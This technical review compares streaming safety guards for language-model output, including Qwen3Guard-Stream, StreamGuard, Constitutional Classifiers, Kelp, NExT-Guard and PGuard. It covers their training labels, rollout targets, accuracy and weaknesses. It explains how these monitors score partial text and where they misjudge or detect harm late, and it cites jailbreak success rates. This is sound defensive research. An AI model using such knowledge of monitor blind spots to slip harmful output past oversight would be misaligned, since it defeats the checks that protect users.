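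They also argue that the mismatch affects training, because labels like Qwen's refer to a token's position under one tokenizer. They attached StreamGuard's training scores to stretches of text instead, and reused them to train a guard on Google's Gemma model. The advantage seems fairly minor, because anyone with Qwen-style labels could convert the position of the first harmful token into a character position and find the matching token in another tokenizer, with an error of about one token. Lenin and colleagues already define the start of the harm as a character position. The Gemma guard also has its own tokenizer, so an operator who pairs it with a different generator faces the same conversion problem during streaming.

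### One state for every conversation

The stream state belongs to a single conversation. The operator's software has to create it, keep it apart from other users' states, send each new token to the machine that holds it, and delete it at the end. If the generator discards part of an answer and rewrites it, the guard has to return to its state from before the discarded part, or it will classify the new text as a continuation of the old.

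These states can need more memory than the guard itself. For each token, the 4B model stores a key and a value, each with 1,024 numbers, at every one of its 36 layers. At two bytes per number, this takes about 147 kilobytes per token, or 9.7 GB for 64 conversations of 1,024 tokens each.

The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang take care of this for ordinary language models, but they support Qwen3Guard-Stream poorly. According to vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen Usage Guide*, an operator can start Qwen3Guard-Gen with a single command. Qwen3Guard-Stream has no output layer for writing text, so it doesn't fit software that expects one. In its model card, Qwen directs SGLang users to a separate development version and promises support in vLLM. İSKİ reports that the vLLM project has since closed the request as "not planned" and that the SGLang version remains unmerged.

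That leaves the general-purpose Transformers library, where the guard's heads come as custom code that runs on the operator's machine. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, this code fails with version 5 of the library. A company with experienced engineers can handle these problems, but a smaller one may find it easier to use Qwen3Guard-Gen on finished responses or pay for Alibaba Cloud's moderation service, which Qwen says uses Qwen3Guard technology.

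### Accuracy against Qwen3Guard-Gen

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a little less accurate than Qwen3Guard-Gen. Each cell in the table shows the average F1 of Qwen3Guard-Gen, then that of Qwen3Guard-Stream. For each test set or language, the averages use the better of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores, as in Qwen's headline results.

| Test sets | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 → 86.3 | 89.3 → 89.1 | 90.0 → 88.3 |
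| English responses | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 → 80.5 | 84.6 → 84.1 | 85.1 → 84.4 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 → 81.9 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 87.1 → 85.0 |
| RTP-LX prompts, 40 languages | 74.8 → 64.4 | 81.6 → 80.2 | 85.0 → 82.7 |
| PolyGuard responses, 17 languages | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The Qwen team describes the average drop as "merely around two points", which is fair, since the mean of the 18 differences is 2.4. But the smallest model loses more than ten points on the RTP-LX prompts. Its printed average of 64.4 may be slightly wrong, because the scores by language in the same table average about 65.8, but the drop would still be nine points. The model's English score rises from 90.2 to 91.1. Most of the loss comes from the 30 languages that the report groups together as "others", where the average falls from 72.2 to 61.5. An operator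 who chose the 0.6B model because it is cheap, and tested it only in English, would miss this loss.

The team attributes the general drop to the guard's partial view of the text and its need to work quickly. A partial view can cause mistakes on responses. If an answer quotes a racist slogan and then explains what is wrong with it, Qwen3Guard-Stream has to judge the quotation without the explanation, which Qwen3Guard-Gen has. The results in the table fit this account, with an average loss of 2.6 points on responses and only 1.1 on prompts if the small model's RTP-LX result is left out.

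That result needs another explanation, since both guards receive the complete prompt before they label it. One possibility, which the Qwen team hasn't tested, is that Qwen3Guard-Gen uses more of what the language model learned about rare languages, because it answers written instructions in words, as the original model did. The heads learned their task only from the safety data, and a small model may have less knowledge of those languages to draw on.

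Among the English response sets, the 8B model loses most on SafeRLHF (70.5 to 64.6) and XSTest (93.7 to 88.9). These losses weaken the team's claim that Qwen3Guard-Stream still beats earlier guards. At the two larger sizes, it beats the best earlier score on only three of the seven response sets. It averages 81.8 at 4B and 81.1 at 8B over all seven, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard-7B, but one of those sets is Qwen's own. On the six public sets, WildGuard-7B averages 81.4, while Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode averages 81.0 at 4B and 80.4 at 8B. Coming close to WildGuard is still a good result for a guard that can't see later tokens.

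Because the heads output probabilities, an operator can set a threshold instead of choosing between strict and loose mode. İSKİ tried this on 1,000 complete BeaverTails responses, flagging a response if its probabilities for Controversial and Unsafe added up to at least 0.30. Compared with taking the most likely label, this raised recall from 79.7% to 86.3% but also raised the false positive rate from 10.3% to 19.3%. Adding the two probabilities worked better than using the Unsafe probability alone, so the Controversial level carries some useful information. However, F1 improved by only one point, and İSKİ chose the threshold on the same responses it used to measure the gain.

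A token-level guard can be as accurate as one that judges finished text. Lenin and colleagues report an average F1 of 83.6 for their 0.8B guard on the same six public sets, the same as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode. They searched for the best decision rule on these test sets, but the average was still 83.3 on the halves they held out of that search. Their guard has only two labels, which makes the task easier, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. The same architecture scored only 72.8 before a second round of training on new examples, so the training data raised the score by almost 11 points.

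## Training labels for unfinished text

Most safety datasets label complete responses. The 400-token burglary answer would have a single label, unsafe, but training a token-level guard requires a target for each of the answer's 400 prefixes. Developers can derive those targets from the existing label or collect new labels, and their choice affects what the guard's score means. A score of 0.9 at token 20 might mean that the first 20 tokens are already harmful, or that the answer will probably become harmful later.

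### Copying the final label

The method that needs the least annotation gives every prefix the label of the whole response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used it at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's message, and another scores the response at every token. The system stops the response when the score passes a threshold.

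For a response of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the loss for the second classifier is

L = λ L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the full response is harmful. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p_t when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p_t) when y is 0. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The researchers kept it, with weight λ, to stop the classifier from fitting the labels too closely.

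Because y is the same in every term, the loss penalises a low score at the first token of a harmful response, even if that token is "The". Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks generic openings as unsafe. They are right about the individual labels, but harmless responses also begin with "The", and there the label is 0. Suppose a share q of the training responses with a given opening are harmful. The average loss at that opening is

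−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. With enough data, copied labels therefore train the classifier to forecast how often responses that start this way turn out harmful.

The weakness of training a classifier to forecast whether an unfinished response will turn out harmful is that the forecast depends on how common harmful responses are in the training set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful and a harmless response that share a harmless opening. If both kinds are equally common in training, the loss pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5. In a product where one response in a thousand is harmful, the correct forecast for a common opening would be close to 0.001. Most longer prefixes also occur only once in the training set, so the classifier gets a single outcome for each and can only generalise from similar prefixes.

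Sharma and colleagues also changed how they compute p_t during training. It starts as the score at token t, and they gradually replace it with the highest score so far, completing the change three quarters of the way through training. Using the highest score matches how the system works, since a later low score can't undo a decision to stop. It also penalises isolated false alarms much more heavily. If a harmless 400-token response scores 0.9 at token 30 and close to 0 everywhere else, the false alarm adds 2.3 to the loss when each token is scored separately. With the highest score so far, the 0.9 counts again at each of the remaining 370 tokens and adds about 850. The researchers made the change gradual because using the highest score from the start would give a training signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

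In automated tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat product, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of the product's traffic. These figures cover the input and output classifiers together, so they don't measure how well copied labels work on their own.

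### Giving less weight to the opening

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, kept one label per conversation but changed how much each token counts. Their classifier reads the generator's hidden states, though the same loss could train an external guard. They average the classifier's raw values over 16 consecutive tokens, which gives a smoothed value z_t, and weight the loss at each token by

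w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ), summed over all tokens s

The temperature τ is 1. A negative z_t means that the classifier considers the text harmless so far, and such tokens get very little weight. Suppose a harmful conversation has an early token with a value of −3, or a 5% chance of harm, and a later one with a value of 3, or 95%. The later token gets 99.75% of the weight, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless conversation with the same two values, nearly all the weight falls on the later token, which is a false alarm. On recorded jailbreak attempts, classifiers trained with both the smoothing and the weighting let the fewest attacks through, and those trained with neither let through the most.

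The weighting also reduces the penalty for late detection. If a classifier's value is −3 until it detects the harm in the burglary answer and 3 afterwards, its loss, ignoring the smoothing, is 0.05 when it detects the harm at token 60 and 0.29 when it does so at token 390. With equal weights, the losses would be 0.49 and 2.97. The 330-token delay therefore adds only 0.24 to the loss with the weighting, compared with about 2.5 with equal weights, so training encourages early detection much less.

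In a month-long trial on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' complete system flagged 0.05% of queries and added only 3.5% as much compute overhead as the previous generation. They compare this flag rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own comparison table gives the previous generation a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic, which makes the improvement much smaller. Most of the compute saving comes from checking all traffic with a very lightweight classifier and passing only about 5.5% to a larger one, a design that has little to do with the labels.

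### Marking the harmful passage

Developers can also mark which part of a response is harmful. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for parts of each response. They used it to train a guard called the Streaming Content Monitor on both token labels and whole-response labels. They report that the monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95, close to that of guards that process the full text, after processing only the first 18% of a response on average.

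In the burglary answer, 18% is 72 tokens, just after the first usable instruction. But a high score that early doesn't prove the monitor found the harmful passage. If most harmful responses in the test comply with the request from their first sentence, a monitor could score well by detecting compliance.

Labels for single tokens are also hard to define. In "check under the plant pots", no single word is harmful, even if the sentence helps a burglar. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that annotators tend to disagree about token-level labels. For its test of timing, the Qwen team therefore asked annotators to find the first harmful sentence, and discarded examples where the annotators disagreed.

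The same report criticises earlier token-level guards, including the Streaming Content Monitor, for mostly approximating token labels from sentence labels or learning them indirectly. If every token in a harmful sentence gets a harmful label, the guard learns to flag the sentence's neutral opening words. This is the same problem with copied labels, but it affects a few words instead of a few paragraphs. Some later designs avoid token labels; *SentGuard* uses sentence labels and *PGuard* uses segment labels.

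### Finding the boundary with rollouts

The Qwen team produced token labels without human annotators, by adapting a method for checking the steps of mathematical solutions. For each response that already has the label Unsafe or Controversial, the procedure is:

1. Take the prefix that ends at token i and have several language models continue it. Each continuation is called a rollout.
2. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen classify every completed response. The prefix meets the first condition if at least 85% of the completed responses are Unsafe or Controversial.
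3. Have a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what follows. The prefix meets the second condition if this judge calls it unsafe.
4. Find the first token at which the prefix meets both conditions. This is the boundary token. Give it and all later tokens the response's original label, and label all earlier tokens Safe.

The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

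The second condition is there because rollouts can exaggerate the risk of a prefix. Once a user has asked for something harmful, language models may produce it after almost any opening, so rollouts alone could place the boundary at "Sure". The rollouts can also correct the prefix judge. If an answer quotes a racist slogan, the judge may label the prefix unsafe as soon as the quotation ends. But if a quarter of the rollouts go on to criticise the slogan, fewer than 85% will be harmful, and the boundary won't fall there.

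The second condition also reduces chance errors. Suppose the team sampled eight rollouts per prefix and required seven to be harmful. A prefix with a true risk of 70% would reach seven about 26% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten such prefixes in a row would do so is about 95%. Since the procedure takes the first token that qualifies, rollouts alone would tend to place the boundary too early.

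This method suits two labels better than three. An answer about chemistry could move from textbook facts to borderline detail and then to dangerous instructions, but if its overall label is Unsafe, its token labels jump straight from Safe to Unsafe. Although Qwen3Guard-Stream can output Controversial followed by Unsafe, these training labels never contain that sequence, so it has no examples of the gradual change that a middle level seems well suited to detect.

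Responses labelled Controversial raise a further difficulty, because the prefix judge can output only safe or unsafe. It might classify every prefix of a borderline response as safe, which would leave no boundary token. The report doesn't explain how the team labelled such responses.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. With eight rollouts at each prefix of the burglary answer, each continuing to the full 400 tokens, the models would generate about 640,000 tokens to label one response. If the search stopped at a boundary at token 60, they would generate about 177,000. The Qwen team considers its labels more accurate than those of earlier token-level guards. This is plausible, but the report doesn't compare the two kinds of labels on the same model.

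### Forecasting the rest of the response

StreamGuard also learns from rollouts, but its training target is the share of them that are harmful. Kavumba and colleagues define the value of a prefix y≤t, given the user's prompt x, as

V*(x, y≤t) = E[O(x, y≤t + continuation)]

O is a judge's score for the completed response, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. E is the expected value, an average over all possible continuations that gives likely ones more weight. Since nobody can list every continuation, the researchers sample M of them and take the plain average, which is known as a Monte Carlo estimate:

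v_t = (1/M) Σ O(x, y≤t + rollout m), summed over m = 1 to M

The reference setup draws four rollouts from each of four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, so M is 16. The judge is Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. If it flags 12 of the 16 completed responses, the target is 0.75.

The guard computes its own score from the hidden state h_t with a linear layer and a sigmoid:

V(x, y≤t) = σ(W h_t + b)

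Training then minimises the cross-entropy between scores and targets:

L = (1/|B|) Σ (1/|S|) Σ L_BCE(V(x, y≤t), v_t)

The inner sum covers the set S of labelled positions in one response, and the outer sum covers the responses in a batch B. At the last token, the target is the dataset's own label for the full response. (The paper prints a minus sign before the whole expression. With the usual definition of L_BCE, that would train the guard to be wrong, so it is probably a misprint.)

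As with copied labels, this loss is lowest when the score equals the true share of harmful continuations, so in principle both methods train the same kind of forecast. A copied label is equivalent to a single rollout, the one in the dataset. If a quarter of a prefix's continuations are harmful, a single rollout gives a target of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging 16 rollouts reduces this to about 0.11. Rollouts also avoid an artificial balance of harmful and harmless responses in the dataset, because they reflect what the four models would write next.

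However, the average F1 on responses varied with the choice of those models, from 81.9 with all four to 80.9 with only the 8B Llama model and 80.4 with only the 7B Qwen model. An operator whose generator corrects itself more readily than these models will probably get scores that are too high.

Labelling every token was unnecessary. The reference setup labels the start of a long response densely and the rest more sparsely. When the researchers labelled about one token in eight throughout, the average score on responses was still 81.9. They generated rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because in their datasets unsafe responses occur only after unsafe prompts. StreamGuard's training data therefore lacks cases like Llama Guard's tiger example, where a safe question gets an unsafe answer.

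### One answer and four sets of targets

Suppose the generator answers the burglary question with a short text that would sound harmless in another setting. The table shows the target at the end of each part, with invented results for eight rollouts per prefix. The prefix judge reads only the answer, as in the Qwen report's formula, while the person who marks the harmful passage also sees the question.

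| Text added | Harmful rollouts | Prefix judge | Copied label | Marked passage | Boundary label | Forecast target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help." | 4 of 8 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 0.50 |
| "Most families keep a spare key outside." | 7 of 8 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 0.88 |
| "Check under the plant pots by the back door," | 8 of 8 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | 1.00 |
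| "and go when nobody on the street can see you." | 8 of 8 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.00 |
| "A key safe would be more secure." | None (end of answer) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | 1.00 |

The boundary comes late because the judge does not see the question, and a homeowner might give a house-sitter the same advice about the plant pots. There is no basis for flagging the answer until it recommends staying out of sight. A judge that saw the question would probably place the boundary one row earlier. Only the marked passage ends before the last sentence, which is harmless on its own.

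Suppose another answer in the training set begins with the same two sentences but continues, "Ask them where theirs is before they leave," and its final label is Safe. The copied labels for the two shared sentences are Unsafe in one answer and Safe in the other, so the guard can only learn a prediction between the two. The forecast targets are about the same in both answers because the rollouts start from the same text.

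But a guard that learned the forecast targets perfectly and used a threshold of 0.5 would stop both answers during their second sentences, blocking harmless advice in the second answer. A guard that learned the boundary labels perfectly would show all of the second answer, but it would also show the first answer's advice on where to look for the key.

### Accuracy and transfer

StreamGuard-8B averages an F1 of 81.9 on six public response sets, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode. Kavumba and colleagues took the 80.4 from Qwen's report and tested their own guard with Qwen's two-token rule. The smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B scores 81.0, so StreamGuard leads the best Qwen version by 0.9 points.

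More than half of StreamGuard's 1.5-point lead over the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where it scores 69.2 against 64.6. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. StreamGuard was trained on BeaverTails' training data, and several researchers worked on both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, so it may have had an advantage on SafeRLHF unrelated to forecasting. StreamGuard scores lower on HarmBench, 83.3 against 85.0.

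The two 8B guards also differ in their base models and training data. The comparison is closer at the smallest size, where Kavumba and colleagues also trained a StreamGuard on a 0.6B Qwen3 model. It averages 79.4 on responses, compared with 78.8 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B in strict mode, but trails on prompts, 82.3 to 84.7. The training data still differ, and a 0.6-point lead on responses is weak evidence that forecast targets make a guard more accurate.

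The direct test would be to train the same model on the same responses three times, once each with copied labels, boundary labels and forecast targets. Kavumba and colleagues' ablations come close, but every version they train uses forecasting. They vary how many tokens get a target, which models write the rollouts, and how to combine the verdicts. The last choice mainly affects timing. Copied labels would take the least compute to add because they need no rollouts.

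There is better evidence that the targets can be reused with other tokenizers. Kavumba and colleagues created them mainly with Llama 3's tokenizer but also trained Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models on them. The table shows average F1 on prompts and responses, and the false positive rate on the acceptable XSTest responses.

| StreamGuard base model | Targets from another tokenizer | Prompts | Responses | False positive rate |
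|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | No | 86.4 | 80.2 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Yes | 85.1 | 81.3 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | Yes | 79.9 | 75.3 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Yes | 85.8 | 80.1 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Yes | 82.3 | 79.4 | 7.2% |

The 1B Gemma guard does better on responses than the 1B Llama guard, even though only the Llama guard's tokenizer matches the targets. A developer can therefore generate the rollouts once and use them to train guards for several model families. The table doesn't show whether the transfer reduces accuracy, because it doesn't include a Gemma guard trained on targets made with Gemma's tokenizer.

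### Stopping before the harm appears

Whether an operator should stop a response that isn't harmful yet depends on the cost of each mistake. Let v be the probability that the response becomes harmful, H the cost of showing the harmful version and B the cost of blocking the harmless one. If the operator had to decide immediately, stopping would be better when vH > (1 − v)B, or

v > B / (B + H)

If showing harm is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless answer, the threshold for stopping an answer is a 0.1 probability of harm. The operator would then stop the spare-key answer at "Happy to help", even though half of its continuations are harmless.

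In practice, the operator can usually wait for a few more words, so the case for forecasting depends on how much damage those words can do. Instructions for making a weapon may take several paragraphs, and a reader who sees one sentence gains little. Waiting for the harm to appear therefore adds almost no risk, and it avoids blocking answers that would have been harmless. Revealing a private address, by contrast, does all its harm within a few tokens. A forecasting guard could flag "She lives at", while a boundary guard might not flag the text until the house number and street were on the screen.

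The published tests don't show that forecasting increases false alarms overall, though it should produce more of them on responses that start badly and end well. On the acceptable XSTest responses, StreamGuard-8B has a false positive rate of 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode has 4.6%. Testing for this particular weakness would require pairs of responses with the same opening and different endings, like the two spare-key answers.

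### Errors from the judging model

Both methods rely on Qwen3Guard to judge the rollouts, so its mistakes end up in the targets. Suppose a judge has recall R and false positive rate F, and a share v of a prefix's continuations are harmful. The expected share of flagged rollouts is

vR + (1 − v)F

With R = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the average target is 0.1 + 0.8v. The target averages 0.1 for a prefix with only harmless continuations and 0.9 for one with only harmful continuations. More rollouts would make the target less noisy but wouldn't remove this bias, because the same judge labels them all. In boundary labelling, the flagged share reaches the 85% threshold on average only when about 94% of continuations are harmful. If recall fell to 80%, even a prefix that always led to harm would often miss the threshold, and the boundary would be placed too late.

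Real errors also cluster by topic. If the judge doesn't recognise a slur, it will probably miss it in all 16 rollouts, and the guard will learn that the slur is safe. StreamGuard's results are consistent with its judge limiting its performance. On the six response sets, the judge, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, averages 83.6 in strict mode, and StreamGuard-8B averages 81.9. StreamGuard equals its judge on BeaverTails and scores lower on the other five, although some of that gap must come from judging the text before it is complete.

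Qwen's second judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a less independent check than it seems because it was one of the models that voted on labels for Qwen3Guard-Gen's training data. If it wrongly labels some kind of text as harmful, Qwen3Guard-Gen may have learned the same mistake, and the two conditions would then agree because of a shared error. A judge from another developer would be a better check.

Because StreamGuard uses strict mode, its targets also don't distinguish Controversial rollouts from Unsafe ones. Results from Ding and colleagues' benchmark suggest that human annotators consider many of the responses Qwen3Guard labels Controversial to be benign, so some of StreamGuard's targets are probably too high. The guard also can't let operators choose between strict and loose mode.

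Developers could keep that choice without generating more rollouts by using the share of each label as a separate target. If one of eight rollouts is Safe, five are Controversial and two are Unsafe, the targets are 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25. A three-class head could learn them with the cross-entropy loss that Qwen3Guard-Stream already uses. The forecast risk for that prefix would be 0.25 in loose mode and 0.875 in strict mode, so the medical service could let the answer continue while the children's tutor stopped it.

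## Guards that read the generator's own hidden states

Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard each run a second language model alongside the generator. A native guard avoids most of that extra computation. The generator already computes a hidden state at every token to choose the next one, and a small classifier can use that state to estimate whether the text is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a native guard, which reads the generator's own hidden states, saves compared with a separate guard model. Their example generator has 27 billion parameters and 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A classifier that uses every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. A native guard also works on the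 generator's own tokens, so the operator doesn't have to convert between tokenizers.

The simplest native guard is a linear classifier with the same formula as StreamGuard's head, applied to one layer of the generator. Researchers call it a linear probe:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the whole guard has 4,097 trained values, one weight for each number and the constant b.

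Lenin and colleagues use almost the same head on their separate 0.8B guard, with two rows of 1,024 weights. Developers can train all the layers of a separate guard to recognise harm, but with a native guard they normally leave the generator frozen, because changing its weights would change its answers. The native guard's classifier can therefore use only what the generator already represents.

### ShieldHead and Kelp

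ShieldHead (2025) puts its classifier on the generator's final layer, next to the output layer that predicts the next token, and scores each generated token separately. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Kelp* that the final layer serves next-token prediction, so its hidden state may reflect the latest words more than the risk of the whole response. They rebuilt ShieldHead as a three-layer network with 92 million weights and tested it on Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard's prompts. Its F1 was 0.585 when they used only the last token's score, but 0.331 when one flagged token was enough to flag the whole response. Their version may understate ShieldHead's performance, since they were testing a competing method, but the drop shows why a streaming guard needs stable scores throughout the response.

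Kelp, which Li and colleagues built at Alibaba, adds a memory. It compresses the hidden state at each token, computes a candidate memory ŝ_t from it, and mixes the candidate with the old memory:

s_t = (1 − z_t) × s_{t−1} + z_t × ŝ_t

The gate z_t is between 0 and 1, and Kelp computes it afresh for each number in the memory at each token. If a number in the memory is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.9, a gate of 0.1 moves it to 0.27 and a gate of 0.8 moves it to 0.76. Training teaches the gate to open for strong evidence and stay nearly closed for neutral words. (Kelp also extrapolates the latest change to anticipate rising risk, but only by 1/2,048 of that change, which can hardly matter.)

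The training data has one label per response. Kelp's loss treats the first ten tokens as harmless and gives the last ten the response's label. In between, it penalises frequent changes and any fall in the harm score. This works for answers that start innocently, but not for very short ones. In a ten-token answer that encourages suicide, nearly every token would be labelled both harmless and harmful.

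Li and colleagues tested the memory and the loss separately. The table gives F1 on the WildGuard prompts.

| Classifier | Loss | Last token decides | Any token can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Ordinary, last token only | 0.241 | 0.498 |
| Memory | Ordinary, last token only | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| No memory | Kelp's loss | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| Memory | Kelp's loss | 0.846 | 0.833 |

Streaming on this set works only when the memory and the new loss are combined. The new loss alone doesn't help, and the memory alone fixes the final verdict but leaves the earlier scores unreliable, because nothing in training constrained them.

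Kelp has 20 million weights and adds 0.42 milliseconds per token, which increases the time for a 1,024-token answer by 1.9%. Li and colleagues trained Kelp on data from each benchmark but used Llama Guard 3 as released, so Kelp's large lead over Llama Guard 3 is weak evidence of what the generator's hidden states contribute. A better estimate is Kelp's lead of nearly seven points over RoBERTa, a small text classifier that scored 0.766 in streaming use and was presumably trained on the same data as Kelp.

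### NExT-Guard

A hidden state mixes many concepts together, so a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero at any given token. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable, such as weapons or a request for personal data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use these features to build a streaming guard without token labels:

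1. Collect whole conversations that already have a label, safe or unsafe, and compute the features at every token.
2. For each conversation, keep the highest value that each feature reaches.
3. Score each feature j by how well it separates the two groups: s_j = (mean over unsafe − mean over safe) / (standard deviation over unsafe + standard deviation over safe).
4. Keep the features with the highest scores, usually 32.

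During streaming, the risk at a token is the sum of the selected features' values, each multiplied by that feature's score s_j. Suppose a feature averages 3.0 in unsafe conversations (standard deviation 1.0) and 0.5 in safe ones (standard deviation 0.5). Its score is (3.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 1.67, so a value of 2 at some token adds 3.3 to the risk there.

Fang and colleagues call the method training-free. The selection step needs no training, but the autoencoder does. They write in the introduction that public autoencoders are enough, but report training one on Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B for their experiments. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B is a separate guard, so the paper's main results don't show how well the method works on a generator.

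NExT-Guard's reported F1 averages 90.8 on three prompt sets and 84.3 on three response sets, well ahead of Qwen3Guard. The lead on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scores 88.8 and no rival scores above 63.7. On BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, it scores 81.2 and 82.9, while the guard whose hidden states it uses scores 84.8 and 85.1. On prompts, the scores listed for Qwen3Guard match its loose mode. In strict mode, the 4B version before distillation scored slightly higher than NExT-Guard on both Aegis sets.

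PGuard's developers later ran NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary generator. Its average F1 fell to 0.634 on eight response sets, and it flagged 58% of the acceptable XSTest responses. F1 fell by only about five points each on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, so the harder test sets explain much of the difference. The developers also had to choose NExT-Guard's thresholds themselves. Even so, a guard that has already learned to recognise harm seems to be a better source of features than an ordinary generator.

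### PGuard's gate over layers

PGuard comes from the same Alibaba group as Kelp. It leaves the generator frozen and uses hidden states from three of its layers, such as layers 20, 24 and 28 of Qwen3.5-9B. The most useful depth differs between generators, so the developers choose the three layers through a short preliminary training run over a larger set of candidates.

At each token, a gate decides how much weight to give each layer. It multiplies the layer's hidden state by a trained vector w_g and applies a softmax to the results:

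s_{t,i} = w_g · h_t^(i)

g_{t,i} = exp(s_{t,i}) / Σ_j exp(s_{t,j})

x_t = Σ_i g_{t,i} h_t^(i)

Here i and j run over the three layers, and x_t is the combined vector. If the layers' scores at some token are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At the next token, the deepest layer might get the most weight instead.

The stateless version of PGuard compresses x_t and classifies it directly. It stores nothing between tokens, so its only information about earlier tokens is what the generator's hidden state already contains.

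### Two kinds of memory

Another version of PGuard keeps moving averages of the hidden states. For each layer and each of several time scales k, it computes

m_t = α_k h_t + (1 − α_k) m_{t−1}, with α_k = 1 − exp(−1/λ_k)

The length λ_k, in tokens, sets how quickly older text loses weight in the average. PGuard averages whole vectors, but the arithmetic is the same for every number in them, so five token scores can illustrate it. The fast average below uses α = 0.5 (λ = 1.4 tokens), the slow one uses α = 0.1 (λ = 9.5 tokens), and both start from 0.

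| Token | Score | Fast average | Slow average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.050 = 0.475 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.475 = 0.288 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.288 = 0.544 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.544 = 0.722 | 0.242 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the raw scores would flag the isolated spike at token 2. The fast average stays below the threshold during the spike and flags the response at token 4, when high scores persist. The slow average wouldn't pass 0.5 until token 10, even if every later score were 0.9. PGuard keeps averages at several speeds and adds an attention step, which compares them with the current token's vector to set how much of each to use.

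The third version uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the same kind of memory as Kelp's. It sets the initial memory from a summary of the prompt, then updates that memory at every response token. Unlike a moving average, whose α is fixed, the GRU can learn to keep some evidence for hundreds of tokens and drop other evidence immediately.

### Segment labels and category thresholds

PGuard's training data includes about 229,000 text samples. Annotations divide each sample into segments and label each segment using 29 harm categories. The loss applies only at selected positions near the end of a segment. In the burglary answer, "check under the plant pots" would be part of a harmful segment, but training wouldn't push the guard to flag "check". This avoids the problem with copying a sentence's label to all its tokens, but the guard signals harm slightly later.

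PGuard outputs a probability for each category and compares it with that category's threshold. The thresholds also differ between prompts and responses, and between text and images. For text responses on Qwen3.5-9B, the GRU version flags medical advice when the probability reaches 95% and legal advice when it reaches 10%. The moving-average version on the same generator has thresholds of 73% and 50% for these categories. These values come from calibration on a validation set, so a low threshold doesn't mean the developers consider the category more dangerous. An operator can tighten or relax any threshold, but has to start from the calibrated value for that version.

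### Accuracy

*PGuard*'s headline result is an average F1 of 0.836 on text prompts with Qwen3.5-9B. The table also gives results for responses and for the main rivals, including YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that writes out its reasoning.

| Guard | Generator it reads | Six prompt sets | Eight response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, stateless | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| PGuard, moving averages | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.833 |
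| PGuard, GRU | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| PGuard, moving averages | Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.858 |
| NExT-Guard | Qwen3-8B | 0.791 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | None (separate) | 0.834 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | None (separate) | 0.814 | 0.866 |
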